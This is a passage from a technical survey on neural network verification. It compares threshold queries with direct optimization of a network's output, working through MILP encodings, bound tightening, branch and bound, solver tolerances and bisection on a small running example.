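The feasibility form includes g ≥ d as a constraint, which tightens the relaxation. For Q(3), the relaxation of f reaches 3 only between x = 2 and x = 3.2, so the constraint cuts the region from [0, 4] to [2, 3.2]. If the solver recomputes the ReLU bounds over this smaller interval, it finds that the first two ReLUs are active throughout. Then f = 2x − 4 − 3a₃, whose relaxed maximum is 2. This is below 3, so the solver proves that the answer is no without splitting, whereas the optimization form needed one split.

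When the answer is yes, maximizing f can help the solver find a witness. For Q(1.5), the relaxation reaches the threshold everywhere from x = 0.6 to x = 3.8, and with a constant objective the linear program may return any of these points. At x = 0.6, the relaxed middle ReLU outputs 0.3 and the relaxed value is 1.5, but the network's real value is 0.6. Maximizing f instead gives x = 3, where the real value is 2, so the first point the solver tries is a witness. This depends on how tight the relaxation is. With the looser inequalities of Reluplex, the relaxed maximum was at x = 1, which is not a witness because f is only 1 there.

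A feasibility program that runs out of time before finding a solution gives no information about p*. An optimization stopped after the first linear program still gives an upper bound of 3.5 on p*, and any input it has tried gives a lower bound. To combine the two forms, one can maximize g with the added constraint g ≥ d and set BestObjStop to d. The Cutoff parameter has much the same purpose as the added constraint.

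### Optimizing the hidden units first

The encoding needs l and u for every unstable ReLU before the solver can start. Lomuscio and Maganti used one "sufficiently large" constant M for all units, which is correct but slows the solver. Giving the middle ReLU of the running example bounds of −10 and 10 instead of −2 and 2 would change its upper line from x/2 to x/2 + 4 and raise the root bound from 3.5 to 15.5.

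Tjeng and colleagues compute bounds for each unit in stages, which they call progressive bounds tightening. They first use interval arithmetic. If it shows that the unit is stable, meaning always active or always inactive, the program needs no binary variable for it, and tighter bounds would not improve the encoding. Otherwise, they maximize and minimize the unit's input over the linear relaxation of the earlier layers, stopping early if the first result shows that the unit is stable.

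The aircraft network from the first section shows why the second stage is worth the extra computation. Suppose a further layer applied a ReLU to the steering angle minus 5. Interval arithmetic bounds the steering angle by [0, 22], so the ReLU's input would lie in [−5, 17] and the unit would appear unstable. The network's two hidden units are always active, so the linear program is exact and gives the true range, [6, 16]. The new ReLU's input therefore lies in [1, 11], so the unit is always active and needs no binary variable.

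Tjeng and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing one at a time and testing on a classifier of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average time per image in seconds.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the main MILP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| Linear programs for every unit, without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
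| Bounds computed for all valid images, not just those near the given one | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
| l and u replaced by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 |

The third row excludes the 3,593 seconds spent once on bounds that all images can share. The last row still uses a separate M for each unit, so its slowdown of about 1,300 times comes from the symmetric bounds alone.

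The full method spends about 98% of its time bounding hidden units. The solver answers the main MILP, which is nominally the yes-or-no question, without branching for more than 95% of the images. On average, only 121 of the network's 4,804 ReLUs remained unstable. A second network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. Most of the work of answering a threshold query can therefore consist of small optimizations that don't depend on the threshold.

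These inner problems can themselves be MILPs, which give tighter bounds than linear programs. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a solve that stops early still yields a correct, though possibly loose, l or u, because the certified bound is valid throughout the search. This corrects an earlier claim that such solves are useful only if they run to the end. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) computes such bounds on one smaller part of the network after another, for networks on which fast bound propagation is too loose.

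### Partial MILPs

Liao and colleagues make the inner MILPs small by giving binary variables to only a few ReLUs and relaxing the rest. Their method goes through the network layer by layer and solves one maximization and one minimization for each unit's input, using the bounds it has already found. With K binary variables, each solve takes at most 2^K linear programs, and the number of solves grows in proportion to the number of units. Solves for units in the same layer can run in parallel.

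The difficulty is choosing which K ReLUs to make binary. For each target unit, Liao and colleagues solve the fully relaxed linear program once and compute the difference between each relaxed ReLU's output at the solution and a real ReLU's output for the same input. For a ReLU that feeds the target directly, the score is this difference times the connecting weight. For a ReLU further back, they estimate how this difference would pass through the layer in between. They prove that a ReLU's score is at least as large as the improvement from making that ReLU binary, so a ReLU with a score of zero can stay relaxed.

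In the running example, the whole relaxation error of 1.5 comes from the middle ReLU, so that unit scores 1.5 and the other two score 0. Making only z₂ binary lowers the bound from 3.5 to 2, which is the true maximum. An earlier heuristic scores each ReLU by the size of its weight times u − l, which gives 8, 12 and 12. The last ReLU therefore scores as high as the middle one, although making z₃ binary would not change the bound. On a convolutional network for small colour photographs with 16,634 units, Liao and colleagues got the same accuracy with 4 binary variables as that heuristic did with 24.

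They then built a verifier that runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and passes the undecided images to partial MILPs. The table shows the percentage of the first 100 test images that each verifier left undecided and its average time per image. The middle column is for a variant of α,β-CROWN that first bounds the early units with full MILPs.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, limit 2,000 s | Variant with full MILPs for early units | Partial MILPs |
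|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 units | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 units | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| Photographs, 16,634 units | 20% (373 s) | too large to run | 11% (417 s) |

On the smallest network, the middle column already shows the full reduction in undecided images, so the gain there comes from optimizing hidden units accurately. Choosing the binary variables well reduces the computation this optimization needs and lets it work on larger networks. Most of the networks Liao and colleagues selected are hard for α,β-CROWN. On a much larger network trained to be easy to verify, both tools decided every image in about two seconds.

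Their settings for the final step combine both formulations. For the photograph network, they add binary variables, up to 300, until the largest violation they have found in the partial MILP is about −0.1. They compute a certified bound only after that, and any bound below zero is enough. If the partial MILP had a solution with a positive violation, further solving could not prove the property without more binary variables.

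### What "exact" means in floating point

A MILP solver finds the exact optimum of a network only in exact arithmetic. In practice, it can accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* says that, by default, a constraint may be violated by up to 10⁻⁶ and a binary variable may differ from a whole number by up to 10⁻⁵. These limits don't scale with the size of the numbers involved.

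The second tolerance matters more for ReLUs. In the running example at x = 3, Gurobi may accept z₂ = 0.99999 as 1. The constraint a₂ ≤ x − 2z₂ then allows a₂ = 1.00002, and with the weight of 3 the objective becomes 2.00006. A solver could answer yes to Q(2.00005), although f never exceeds 2. The error grows with the constants in the encoding. With l = −1,000 instead of −2, the same deviation in z₂ allows a₂ = 1.01 and an objective of 2.03. Gurobi's example of a constraint with a needlessly large constant has the same flaw. Tight bounds on hidden units therefore make the answer more accurate as well as faster to compute.

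Gurobi describes the solutions that pass only because of the tolerances as a gray zone. The solver accepts these solutions if it finds them but does not search for them. Gurobi's example is a program with the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰, which the solver can report as feasible or as infeasible. Similarly, it may answer yes or no to a query with d just above p*. Running the network on the returned input exposes a false yes, since f(3) is 2 and not 2.00005. The false counterexamples that Bunel and colleagues found among their collision-detection problems were errors of this kind.

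A false no is more dangerous because there is no witness to check. *GUROBI MIP Integrality*, from the documentation of the AIMMS modelling system, warns that Gurobi may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the tolerances are too small. Gurobi documents a wrong verdict on a linear program unrelated to neural networks. Its staff took a program with a known optimum of about −4,497 and multiplied or divided its columns by random factors, which produces a mathematically equivalent program. With factors up to 10⁷, the solver still found the optimum, though with warnings. With factors up to 10⁸, it stopped almost at once and wrongly reported "Infeasible or unbounded model". Gurobi attributes this to fixed tolerances applied to badly scaled numbers and does not consider it a bug.

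In the feasibility form, a verifier would read a verdict of "infeasible" as a proof that the property holds. In the optimization form, the program always has a solution, since every input in X gives the network some output, so the same verdict is an error. Checking for this verdict catches only one kind of failure, because a solver can still report a wrong bound.

Lomuscio and Maganti recognized the danger in 2017 and loosened the constraints that link the layers. Each constraint can be violated by a small nonnegative amount, and the solver minimizes the sum of these amounts, which may not exceed 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴ if the inputs are binary. Their feasibility program therefore has an objective, which measures numerical error instead of the network's output. The change makes a false no less likely and a false yes more likely, but only a false yes can be caught by running the network.

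## Branch and bound with a fixed threshold and with a moving one

A MILP solver runs branch and bound internally, and the user can influence it only through settings such as BestObjStop and Cutoff. Verifiers written for neural networks implement the search themselves. In these verifiers, the two formulations differ mainly in the number that the search compares with each part's certified bound. An optimizer uses the incumbent, which rises as the search finds better inputs, while a decision procedure uses the fixed threshold d.

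### The two pruning rules

Bunel and colleagues state the algorithm for a minimum. For a maximum, it becomes:

1. Set the incumbent to −∞ and the overall certified bound to +∞, and put X on a list of open parts.
2. Take a part off the list and split it into smaller parts.
3. For each smaller part, evaluate g at some input inside it and compute a certified bound.
4. If that value of g is above the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent. Remove every part from the list whose certified bound is below it.
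5. If the smaller part's certified bound is above the incumbent, add the part to the list.
6. Set the overall certified bound to the highest bound on the list.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the overall bound exceeds the incumbent by no more than a tolerance ε. Return the incumbent.

The algorithm leaves open which part to take next, how to split it and how to compute the bounds. In their implementation, Bunel and colleagues take the part with the highest certified bound, evaluate g at randomly sampled inputs, and compute certified bounds with the triangle relaxation. They rebuild the triangles for every part, with new values of l and u for each ReLU. Ehlers's verifier, Planet, also uses triangles but computes them only once. In a comparison where both methods split ReLUs, the one that rebuilds the triangles verified far more properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

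To answer a threshold query, Bunel and colleagues start the incumbent at the threshold instead of −∞, so the search can discard a part as soon as its bound falls below the threshold, even if it has not yet found a good input. They also stop the search at the first input whose value reaches the threshold. If the list of parts becomes empty first, the answer is no.

An optimizer can drop parts whose bound equals the incumbent, as step 5 does, because they cannot contain anything better. But a decision procedure for Q(d) has to keep parts whose bound equals d and accept inputs where g equals d. Otherwise, it tests whether g can be strictly greater than d. In the running example, the part 2 ≤ x ≤ 4 has a certified bound of exactly 2. A search for Q(2) that dropped this part before evaluating x = 3 would answer no, although f(3) = 2.

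Bunel and colleagues point out that a decision procedure can add the constraint g ≥ d to the relaxation and check whether any solution remains, instead of computing the certified bound. A solution remains exactly when the relaxed maximum is at least d, so both methods discard the same parts. The check can stop at the first solution it finds, but it does not show how far a part's bound is from d.

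### The running example, node by node

Each part for which the search computes a bound counts as one node. The pseudocode splits X without bounding it first, but the counts below include a bound for X because that bound alone sometimes settles the question. The search uses the triangle relaxation, evaluates f at the input where the relaxed value is highest, and splits the middle ReLU.

On X, the bound is 3.5 and the relaxed maximum is at x = 3, where f is 2. If the middle ReLU is inactive (x ≤ 2), the bound is 1, and if it is active (x ≥ 2), the bound is 2. Both branch bounds are exact.

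| Task | After bounding X | After the split | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(4) | 3.5 is below 4, so the answer is no | | 1 |
| Q(3) | undecided | 1 and 2 are below 3, so the answer is no | 3 |
| Q(2.1) | undecided | 1 and 2 are below 2.1, so the answer is no | 3 |
| Q(1.5) | f(3) = 2, so the answer is yes | | 1 |
| Find p* | the incumbent is 2 | neither bound is above 2, so p* = 2 | 3 |

How quickly the search answers Q(1.5) depends on which input it evaluates. The function is 0 at x = 2, the midpoint of X, so a search that evaluated midpoints would have to split. It would then find the witness x = 3 at the midpoint of the active part.

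### Turning Reluplex into an optimizer

Reluplex was designed only for the decision problem. At each node of its search, some ReLUs have a fixed state and the rest are undetermined. Reluplex solves a linear program that has the constant objective 0, requires the output to violate the property, and relaxes each undetermined ReLU with the loose inequalities given in the first section. If the program has no solution, no input covered by the node violates the property. If it has one, Reluplex checks whether the solution satisfies the real ReLU equations. If not, it either tries to repair the solution or splits a ReLU.

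Strong and colleagues describe this check as a function that returns one of three results for a part: "violated", with a counterexample, "holds" or "unknown". To optimize, they replace it with a function that also receives the incumbent as an argument. The new function works as follows:

- It solves the same linear program with g as the objective. This gives a certified bound for the part.
- If the bound is below the incumbent, it returns "worse than the optimum", and the search drops the part.
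- Otherwise, it runs the network on the input from the linear program. If the network's value equals the bound, that value is the part's maximum, and the function returns it.
- If the values differ, it returns "unknown", and the search splits the part.

Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the linear program is exact and the function cannot return "unknown", so the search terminates. Finding a real input ended the search in the verifier, but here the search continues, and the input can raise the incumbent.

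On the running example, the linear program for X has its maximum of 7 at x = 1, where the network's value is 1, so the function returns "unknown". Strong and colleagues mention two rules for choosing the ReLU to split. One takes the ReLU that the solution violates most, which is the middle one, since its output in the solution is 2 instead of 0. The two parts then have exact bounds of 1 and 2, and the search ends after three nodes. The other rule takes the earliest ReLU still undetermined. If the search recomputes all bounds after the split, the part with the first ReLU inactive has an exact bound of 1, but the part with it active still has a bound of 7. The search must then split the middle ReLU as well, and ends after five nodes.

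The published pseudocode updates the incumbent only when the function has found a part's exact maximum. Bunel and colleagues' algorithm can update it using any input at which it has evaluated g. With the triangle relaxation, this algorithm has an incumbent of 2 after the first node of the running example. Strong and colleagues' function would evaluate f(3) = 2, compare it with 3.5, and return "unknown" without keeping the value. A converted verifier could keep these values with almost no extra computation.

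Strong and colleagues illustrate the search with a small tree. After two splits, the solution of a linear program satisfies all the ReLU equations and has the value 9. The search then drops a part whose bound is 7, since it can't improve on 9. The last part is infeasible because no input produces that combination of ReLU states, so 9 is the optimum. They built the method into the verifier Marabou and call the result MarabouOpt. A later section compares its running times with those of other solvers.

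### Why a decision needs no more nodes than an optimum

In the running example, no query took more nodes than finding p*, and refuting Q(4) took fewer than refuting Q(3). Both observations hold in general if the threshold does not affect a part's certified bound, how the search splits the part, or the inputs at which it evaluates g. All the searches then explore the same tree and differ only in where they stop. The root of the tree is X, and below each part are the smaller parts that the split produces. A part's ancestors are the larger parts above it.

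**Refuting a higher threshold never takes more nodes than refuting a lower one.** Let d′ > d > p*. Neither Q(d) nor Q(d′) has a witness, so each search ends only when it has discarded everything. The search for Q(d) therefore visits a part exactly when all of the part's ancestors have bounds of at least d, and the same holds for d′. Bounds of at least d′ are also at least d, so the search for Q(d) visits every part that the search for Q(d′) visits.

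This argument does not depend on the order in which the searches visit the parts, and it does not require bounds to improve after every split.

**If a threshold query and the search for the exact p\* visit parts in the same order, the threshold query never takes more nodes.** "The same order" means that both searches always take the earliest open part on a single list, which contains every part in the tree and places each part after its ancestors.

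Suppose first that the answer to Q(d) is no, so d > p*. If the decision procedure visits a part, all of the part's ancestors have bounds of at least d. The optimizer's incumbent never exceeds p*, so it is always below these bounds, and the optimizer must visit the part too.

Now suppose the answer is yes, and let P be the part in which the optimizer first finds a value of at least d. Until then, its incumbent is below d, so any part it discards has a bound below d, and the decision procedure discards that part too. Before reaching P, the decision procedure therefore visits only parts that the optimizer also visits. It reaches P because P and all its ancestors contain the input that the optimizer found there, so their bounds are at least d. It then evaluates the same input and stops.

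Depth-first and breadth-first search have such an order. So does taking the part with the highest bound first, provided that the search lowers a part's bound to its parent's whenever the part's bound is higher. Lowering the bound this way is always valid, because a part cannot have a higher maximum than a larger part that contains it.

The word "exactly" is necessary because finding an approximate optimum can take fewer nodes than answering the decision problem. In the running example, an optimizer with a tolerance of ε = 2 would stop after one node, since the bound of 3.5 is only 1.5 above the incumbent, while refuting Q(2.1) takes three nodes. This can happen only for thresholds between p* and p* + ε. For any higher threshold, the optimizer has to visit all the parts that the decision procedure visits.

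When the answer is yes, a lower threshold can take longer to check than a higher one, because the search discards fewer parts. A depth-first search can then spend a long time in a part that it would have discarded immediately with a higher threshold.

Experiments by Bunel and colleagues fit the result for refutations. They varied the margin of a property on a network with 10 inputs and four layers of 25 units. Every solver they tested took much longer when the margin was small, whether the property held or failed. They conclude that properties with small margins are hard in themselves and not just for one solver.

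### When the threshold changes the bounds and the splits

In real verifiers, the threshold often does affect the bounds, contrary to the assumption made so far. Reluplex and Planet include the output constraint in their relaxations. In the running example, this constraint alone can replace the split, as with the MILP for Q(3). In each round, the verifier finds the smallest and largest x at which the relaxation still reaches the threshold and rebuilds the triangles on that interval. The table shows the bound on f after each round.

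| Constraint | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f ≥ 3 | 2 | | |
| f ≥ 2.1 | 2.72 | 2 | |
| f ≥ 2 | 2.77 | 2.06 | 2 |

The queries Q(3) and Q(2.1) then take one node each instead of three, although the second needs more work in that node. An optimizer can use the same method with its incumbent in place of d. Once it has found f(3) = 2, the third row of the table proves, without any split, that 2 is the maximum. The linear program of Strong and colleagues does not include this constraint. The example is favourable because it has only one input. In a network with thousands of inputs, one constraint on the output would probably narrow each input's interval much less.

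Both Reluplex and Planet also use *conflict analysis*, which identifies combinations of ReLU states that cannot lead to a witness, so the search can skip them elsewhere. Which combinations are ruled out depends on the threshold. For Q(1.5), the middle ReLU cannot be inactive, because f is at most 1 on that part, but for Q(0.5) it can, and x = 1 is a witness. A combination ruled out for one threshold is also ruled out for every higher one, but it may contain a witness for a lower one. An optimizer can therefore keep all its conflicts, since its incumbent only rises, while a series of separate queries can reuse them only when the threshold goes up.

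The splits depend on d in some verifiers but not in others. Reluplex gives priority to ReLUs that it has had to repair often, and the solutions it repairs all satisfy the output constraint, so its choice depends on d. The input-splitting rules in α,β-CROWN do not depend on d. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. One halves the longest side of the box. The other uses the linear bound that the verifier has already computed for the part. It multiplies the absolute value of each input's coefficient in this bound by the length of that input's interval, then halves the interval with the largest product. Changing d changes only the constant term of the bound, so the choice stays the same.

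The threshold can also affect how much work each node takes. In α,β-CROWN, the lower side of a ReLU's relaxation is the line αc, with α between 0 and 1, and the verifier can adjust the slopes step by step to improve the bound. A decision procedure could stop adjusting as soon as the bound falls below d, and an optimizer as soon as it falls below the incumbent. Stopping early doesn't change which parts the search visits, but nodes take less work when the threshold is well above p*.

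The number of nodes is therefore a good measure of time only for searches that compute their bounds in the same way. Bunel and colleagues measured an average of 1.5 milliseconds per node for Planet and 1.81 seconds for their best method, about 1,200 times as long. Their method still verified 98.4% of 188 collision-avoidance properties within an hour, while Reluplex, the best of the earlier tools, verified 79.3% in two hours.

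### The order of the search

The proofs above imply that the order in which a search visits the parts can matter when the answer is yes but not when it is no. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) use this in their verifier Oliva, presented in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Oliva first visits the parts that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how many splits produced each part and how far its bound is above the threshold. More splits reduce relaxation error, so a bound that is still high after many splits is more likely to reflect a real violation.

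In Zhang and colleagues' example, the network has two inputs between 0 and 1. After the first split, the bounds of the two parts exceed the threshold by 1.8 and 2.0. Breadth-first search splits both parts and finds a counterexample after seven nodes. Oliva splits the part with the larger excess first and finds one after five. Zhang and colleagues report speedups of up to 25 times on networks for handwritten digits and up to 80 times on networks for small colour photographs, with the gains concentrated on properties that fail. A second variant of Oliva sometimes visits less promising parts at random early in the search, in case the estimates are misleading.

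They argue that Oliva loses almost nothing when the property holds, since it then visits the same parts in a different order. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of Oliva's authors, later compared Oliva with α,β-CROWN in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. They ran both tools on 500 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Oliva found 44 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 7, but Oliva proved only 284 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 364. The order of visits alone can't explain this difference in proofs, so the tools must also differ in their bounds, their splits or the speed of their code.

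### Using the distance to the threshold to skip nodes

Ren and colleagues' method, BMiner, uses the threshold much more directly. In ordinary branch and bound, the search fixes the state of one ReLU after another along each path down the tree, until the bound falls from above d to below d and the search can discard that part. Ren and colleagues call the set of these crossing points, one for each path, the *verdict boundary*. BMiner fixes several ReLUs at once to skip the nodes in between, where ordinary branch and bound would compute a bound at each one.

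BMiner's search has two versions. The first tries steps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the bound falls below d, then uses binary search to find the exact crossing point. The second estimates the crossing point from the bounds already computed. For example, if the bound exceeds d by 3 at the root and by 1 after four splits, it has fallen by 0.5 per split, so BMiner next tries the node after six splits. It then corrects the estimate using the bound there.

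Finding the exact crossing point is worth the effort because each split on the path leaves another part to examine. If the search discards a part after six splits, six others remain, each of which follows the path up to one of the splits and takes the opposite state there. If five splits had been enough, only five would remain.

The method relies on bounds that do not worsen along a path. With Planet's relaxation, a split can never make the bound worse. In α,β-CROWN it can, because the verifier chooses new slopes for each part, and these may be worse than the old ones. Ren and colleagues found that, on five networks, between 96.6% and 99.9% of the steps from a part to a smaller one did not worsen the bound. On four of the networks, at least 97% of paths had no step that worsened it. On the fifth, a digit classifier with four layers of 256 units, the share was 72.3%, because one bad step near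 the root counts against every path below it. Such steps can only slow the search, because BMiner only reports that a property holds if it has a certified bound below the threshold for every remaining part.

Compared with α,β-CROWN, the second version reduced the average running time by 17.0% to 29.2%, depending on the network. In the best case it reduced the running time by 44.7%, and in the worst case it was 16.7% slower because it overshot the crossing point and had to go back. The first version saved only about 4% on average. The second version also proved 373 properties instead of 364 and found 12 counterexamples instead of 7.

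How far BMiner jumps depends on the distance to the threshold d, so different thresholds lead to different trees, and the proofs about node counts no longer apply. An optimizer could measure the distance to its incumbent instead. But each time the incumbent rises, the crossing points move closer to the root, and some of the work of locating them is wasted.

### Three modes in α,β-CROWN

The α,β-CROWN interface separates the tasks into three modes. Li and colleagues describe them in their tutorial on controllers for physical systems, but the descriptions apply to any network.

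The function `verify` answers a threshold question with "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It first runs a gradient-based attack from many starting points to look for a counterexample. If the attack fails, it computes certified bounds once for the whole region. It starts branch and bound only if these bounds don't settle the question, and then runs further attacks on the smaller parts of the region. Output conditions must use < or >, so in the running example a user can ask for a proof of f < 2.1 but not of f ≤ 2.

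The function `compute_bounds` returns certified lower and upper bounds on the output. By default, it refines them by branch and bound for up to 360 seconds. A user who needs only rough bounds can limit the search to one iteration, which gives the root bound.

The functions `minimize` and `maximize` return an input and its value. On each part, the verifier computes a certified bound and runs the gradient attack to find a good input. It discards parts whose certified bound cannot beat the best input so far, and stops when its budget runs out. The returned value is the incumbent, the best value found so far, though Li and colleagues call it the optimal value and say it comes with a certificate of optimality when its gap to the certified bound is small. On the running example, a call to `maximize` that ran out of time early might return 1, at x = 1. To be sure that an output never exceeds some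 number, a user therefore needs `verify` or `compute_bounds`.

The verifier processes tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. Batching does not change the number of parts in a refutation, because their order is irrelevant. An optimizer may do some unnecessary work, because a new incumbent comes too late to rule out other parts in the same batch.

### Bounding the optimum from both sides

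*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) is a verifier that can stop either when it has answered a threshold query or when it has determined the optimum to within ε. It takes its certified bounds from β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles split ReLUs. E-Globe's main contribution is a better way to find incumbents.

For each unstable ReLU with input c and output a, E-Globe introduces a second variable b and requires

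c = a − b,  a ≥ 0,  b ≥ 0,  a·b = 0

The last equation forces a or b to be zero. If b is zero, then a = c and the ReLU is active. If a is zero, then c = −b, which is at most zero, and the ReLU is inactive. The constraints describe the ReLU exactly without binary variables, so every solution corresponds to an actual input and the network's output for it. However, the constraints are not linear, and E-Globe's solver searches locally, so in the running example it could stop at the lower peak, x = 1. For numerical reasons, the solver accepts a product a·b slightly above zero. Li and colleagues report that this changes the resulting value by less than 0.00001.

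Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the solution is the best point on its linear piece of the network. One condition is that no unstable ReLU has an input of exactly zero. But the best point on one piece can be far from the best point overall, so the claim that the incumbents are close to the optimum rests on measurements from small networks with two hidden layers. On 100 photographs with perturbations of up to 0.03, the incumbents were on average 0.003 away from the true optimum, and those from a gradient attack were 0.204 away. With perturbations of up to 0.01, the distances were 0.0005 and 0.17. Li and colleagues report that the attack produced a valid bound for only 42% and 21% of the images in the two settings, but any input that an attack tries gives a valid incumbent, so these percentages reflect how they counted. The attack took 0.002 seconds on average.

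On ten images of digits with perturbations of up to 0.1, E-Globe's incumbents were 0.43 away from the optimum on average, and the certified bounds of α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes but does not split, were 35.5 away. Almost all of the gap at the root therefore comes from the relaxation. E-Globe's incumbents still cannot replace the certified bounds, because an incumbent cannot prove that a property holds.

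In sign-changed form, E-Globe looks for an input with a positive violation. It stops when it finds one, when the certified bound falls below zero, or when the gap is at most ε. The user can also ask for the optimum even when the sign is known. The published pseudocode discards a part once its certified bound is below zero, which is the rule for a fixed threshold. To find the optimum of a property that holds, the search would have to compare each part's bound with the incumbent instead.

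The pseudocode also appears to contain an error. After a split, it sets the overall certified bound to the lowest of the old bound and the bounds of the two new parts. In the running example, the lowest of 3.5, 1 and 2 would give 1 as an upper bound on f, although f(3) = 2. The correct value is the highest bound among the remaining parts, as in the algorithm of Bunel and colleagues. The accompanying text describes the update only as using all remaining parts, so the program itself may well be correct.

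E-Globe also uses the incumbent, the best input found so far, to choose splits. It records which ReLUs are active at that input and gives a higher score to splits that agree with this pattern. On the one instance that Li and colleagues tested, the certified bound improved faster than with the standard rule, most clearly after about 200 rounds of splitting. A decision procedure that only compares bounds with d lacks this information, so searching for the optimum can help to answer a threshold query.

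E-Globe solves for an incumbent only once every several nodes, because doing so takes longer than computing a bound. Each solve starts from the previous solution, since fixing one ReLU changes only a few of the equations. In one representative case, starting this way made the solver 2 to 5 times as fast.

Li and colleagues report that E-Globe's total running time is two to three orders of magnitude shorter than a MILP solver's, depending on ε. The curve relating speedup to ε comes from a single image, on which the MILP solver took more than 2,000 seconds. In another comparison, on 100 images, E-Globe was about 100 times as fast on problems with more than about 120 binary variables. But E-Globe only had to find an incumbent in that test, while the MILP solver also had to prove that no better input exists. Li and colleagues classify E-Globe as formally incomplete.

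## Recovering the optimal value from repeated threshold queries

Many verifiers answer only threshold queries. We can still use one to find p*, without changing its code, because the answer to Q(d) is yes for every d up to p* and no for every d above it. We only need to locate the point where the answer changes.

### Bisection

Bisection keeps an interval that contains p* and halves it with each query. Given a tolerance τ, it works as follows:

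1. Evaluate g at some input in X and call the result l. Compute a certified bound on g over X and call it u. Then l ≤ p* ≤ u.
2. If u − l ≤ τ, stop and return l, u and the best input found.
3. Let d = (l + u)/2 and ask Q(d).
4. If the answer is yes, set l = d and keep the witness. If it is no, set u = d.
5. Go back to step 2.

At every stage, we have an input with a value of at least l and a proof that no input has a value above u. An optimizer with tolerance τ ends with the same kind of result.

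The number of queries follows from the width of the interval. If the starting width is W, the width after k queries is W/2^k, and the search stops as soon as this is at most τ. That happens when 2^k ≥ W/τ, so the number of queries is

k = ⌈log₂(W/τ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula does not involve the size of the network or the position of p*. Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds three or four queries. A loose starting bound matters just as little. In the running example with τ = 0.1, starting from the root bound of 3.5 takes six queries, and starting from interval arithmetic's bound of 10 takes seven.

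Some verifiers do not report any bound on g. MarabouBin, a bisection program that Strong and colleagues built around the verifier Marabou, therefore starts with queries to find the upper end of the interval. One way is to double the threshold until the answer is no. In the running example, Q(1) and Q(2) return yes and Q(4) returns no, so bisection can start from [2, 4]. MarabouBin then bisects until the interval is narrower than 0.0001. Starting from [0, 3.5], this would take 16 queries.

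The formula also doesn't account for how long each query takes. The thresholds approach p* as the search goes on, and thresholds near p* are the hardest to refute. As shown in the previous section, if the threshold does not affect the bounds or the splits, a single query never takes more nodes than finding p* exactly with the same search. Under that condition, k queries take at most k times as many nodes as direct optimization. A later section compares the measured running times of the two approaches.

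### Six queries on the running example

In this example, the interval runs from f(0) = 0 to the root bound of 3.5, and τ = 0.1. Each query uses the same branch and bound as the worked example in the previous section.

| Query | Threshold d | Answer | New interval | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | yes | [1.75, 3.5] | 1 |
| 2 | 2.625 | no | [1.75, 2.625] | 3 |
| 3 | 2.1875 | no | [1.75, 2.1875] | 3 |
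| 4 | 1.96875 | yes | [1.96875, 2.1875] | 1 |
| 5 | 2.078125 | no | [1.96875, 2.078125] | 3 |
| 6 | 2.0234375 | no | [1.96875, 2.0234375] | 3 |

The search takes 14 nodes, not counting the one that supplied the starting bound. Direct optimization takes 3 and returns p* = 2 exactly. All four refutations bound the same three parts, X and its two halves, and get the same numbers each time. (A verifier can avoid some of this repetition by keeping information between queries, as the next section describes.)

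A query answered yes takes one node because the verifier evaluates the real network at the relaxation's best input, x = 3. If it evaluated midpoints instead, every query would take three nodes and the whole search would take 18.

### Using more of each answer

Bisection as described doesn't use the network's output at the witness. When Q(1.75) returns yes, the witness is x = 3, where the network outputs 2, so the lower end can move to 2 instead of 1.75. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016), which covers solvers for logical formulas that contain arithmetic, presents this version. The new lower end is never below d, so each step still at least halves the interval, and the total number of steps can't exceed the number given by the formula.

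In the running example, the interval after the first query is [2, 3.5]. The next four thresholds, 2.75, 2.375, 2.1875 and 2.09375, are all above p*, so each query is answered no. The search ends with [2, 2.09375] after 5 queries and 13 nodes. The improvement removes one query that was answered yes and took a single node, but the four refutations remain. The lower end is exact after the first query, and the other four only lower the upper end.

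A "no" answer can also lower the upper end of the interval below the threshold. To refute Q(2.75), the search discards two parts of X whose certified upper bounds on f are 1 and 2. Together they cover X, so f never exceeds 2, and the upper end can drop to 2. With both improvements, bisection finds the exact optimum in 2 queries and 4 nodes. Lowering the upper end this way requires the verifier to report the highest bound among the discarded parts, but many return only the verdict. A verifier that reports this bound may still return a number only slightly below d if it stops tightening each bound once it falls below d.

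Evaluating the witness can also expose a wrong no, which bisection can't otherwise detect. Suppose rounding errors make the verifier return no for Q(1.75). The interval becomes [0, 1.75] and every later threshold is below p*, so plain bisection gets five yes answers in a row and ends with [1.695, 1.75], which does not contain p*. If the program runs the network on each witness, it may find that the witness for Q(0.875), x = 3, has the value 2. This is above the upper end of 1.75, so an earlier no must be wrong.

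If the verifier times out and returns "unknown" for Q(d), neither end of the interval can move to d. The search can still use one bisection to look for a higher threshold that the verifier can refute and another to look for a better witness. The final interval is valid, though it may be wider than τ. If the verifier computes only the root bound and one value of f, repeated queries give no tighter interval for p* than the [2, 3.5] found at the first node.

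### Thresholds away from the midpoint

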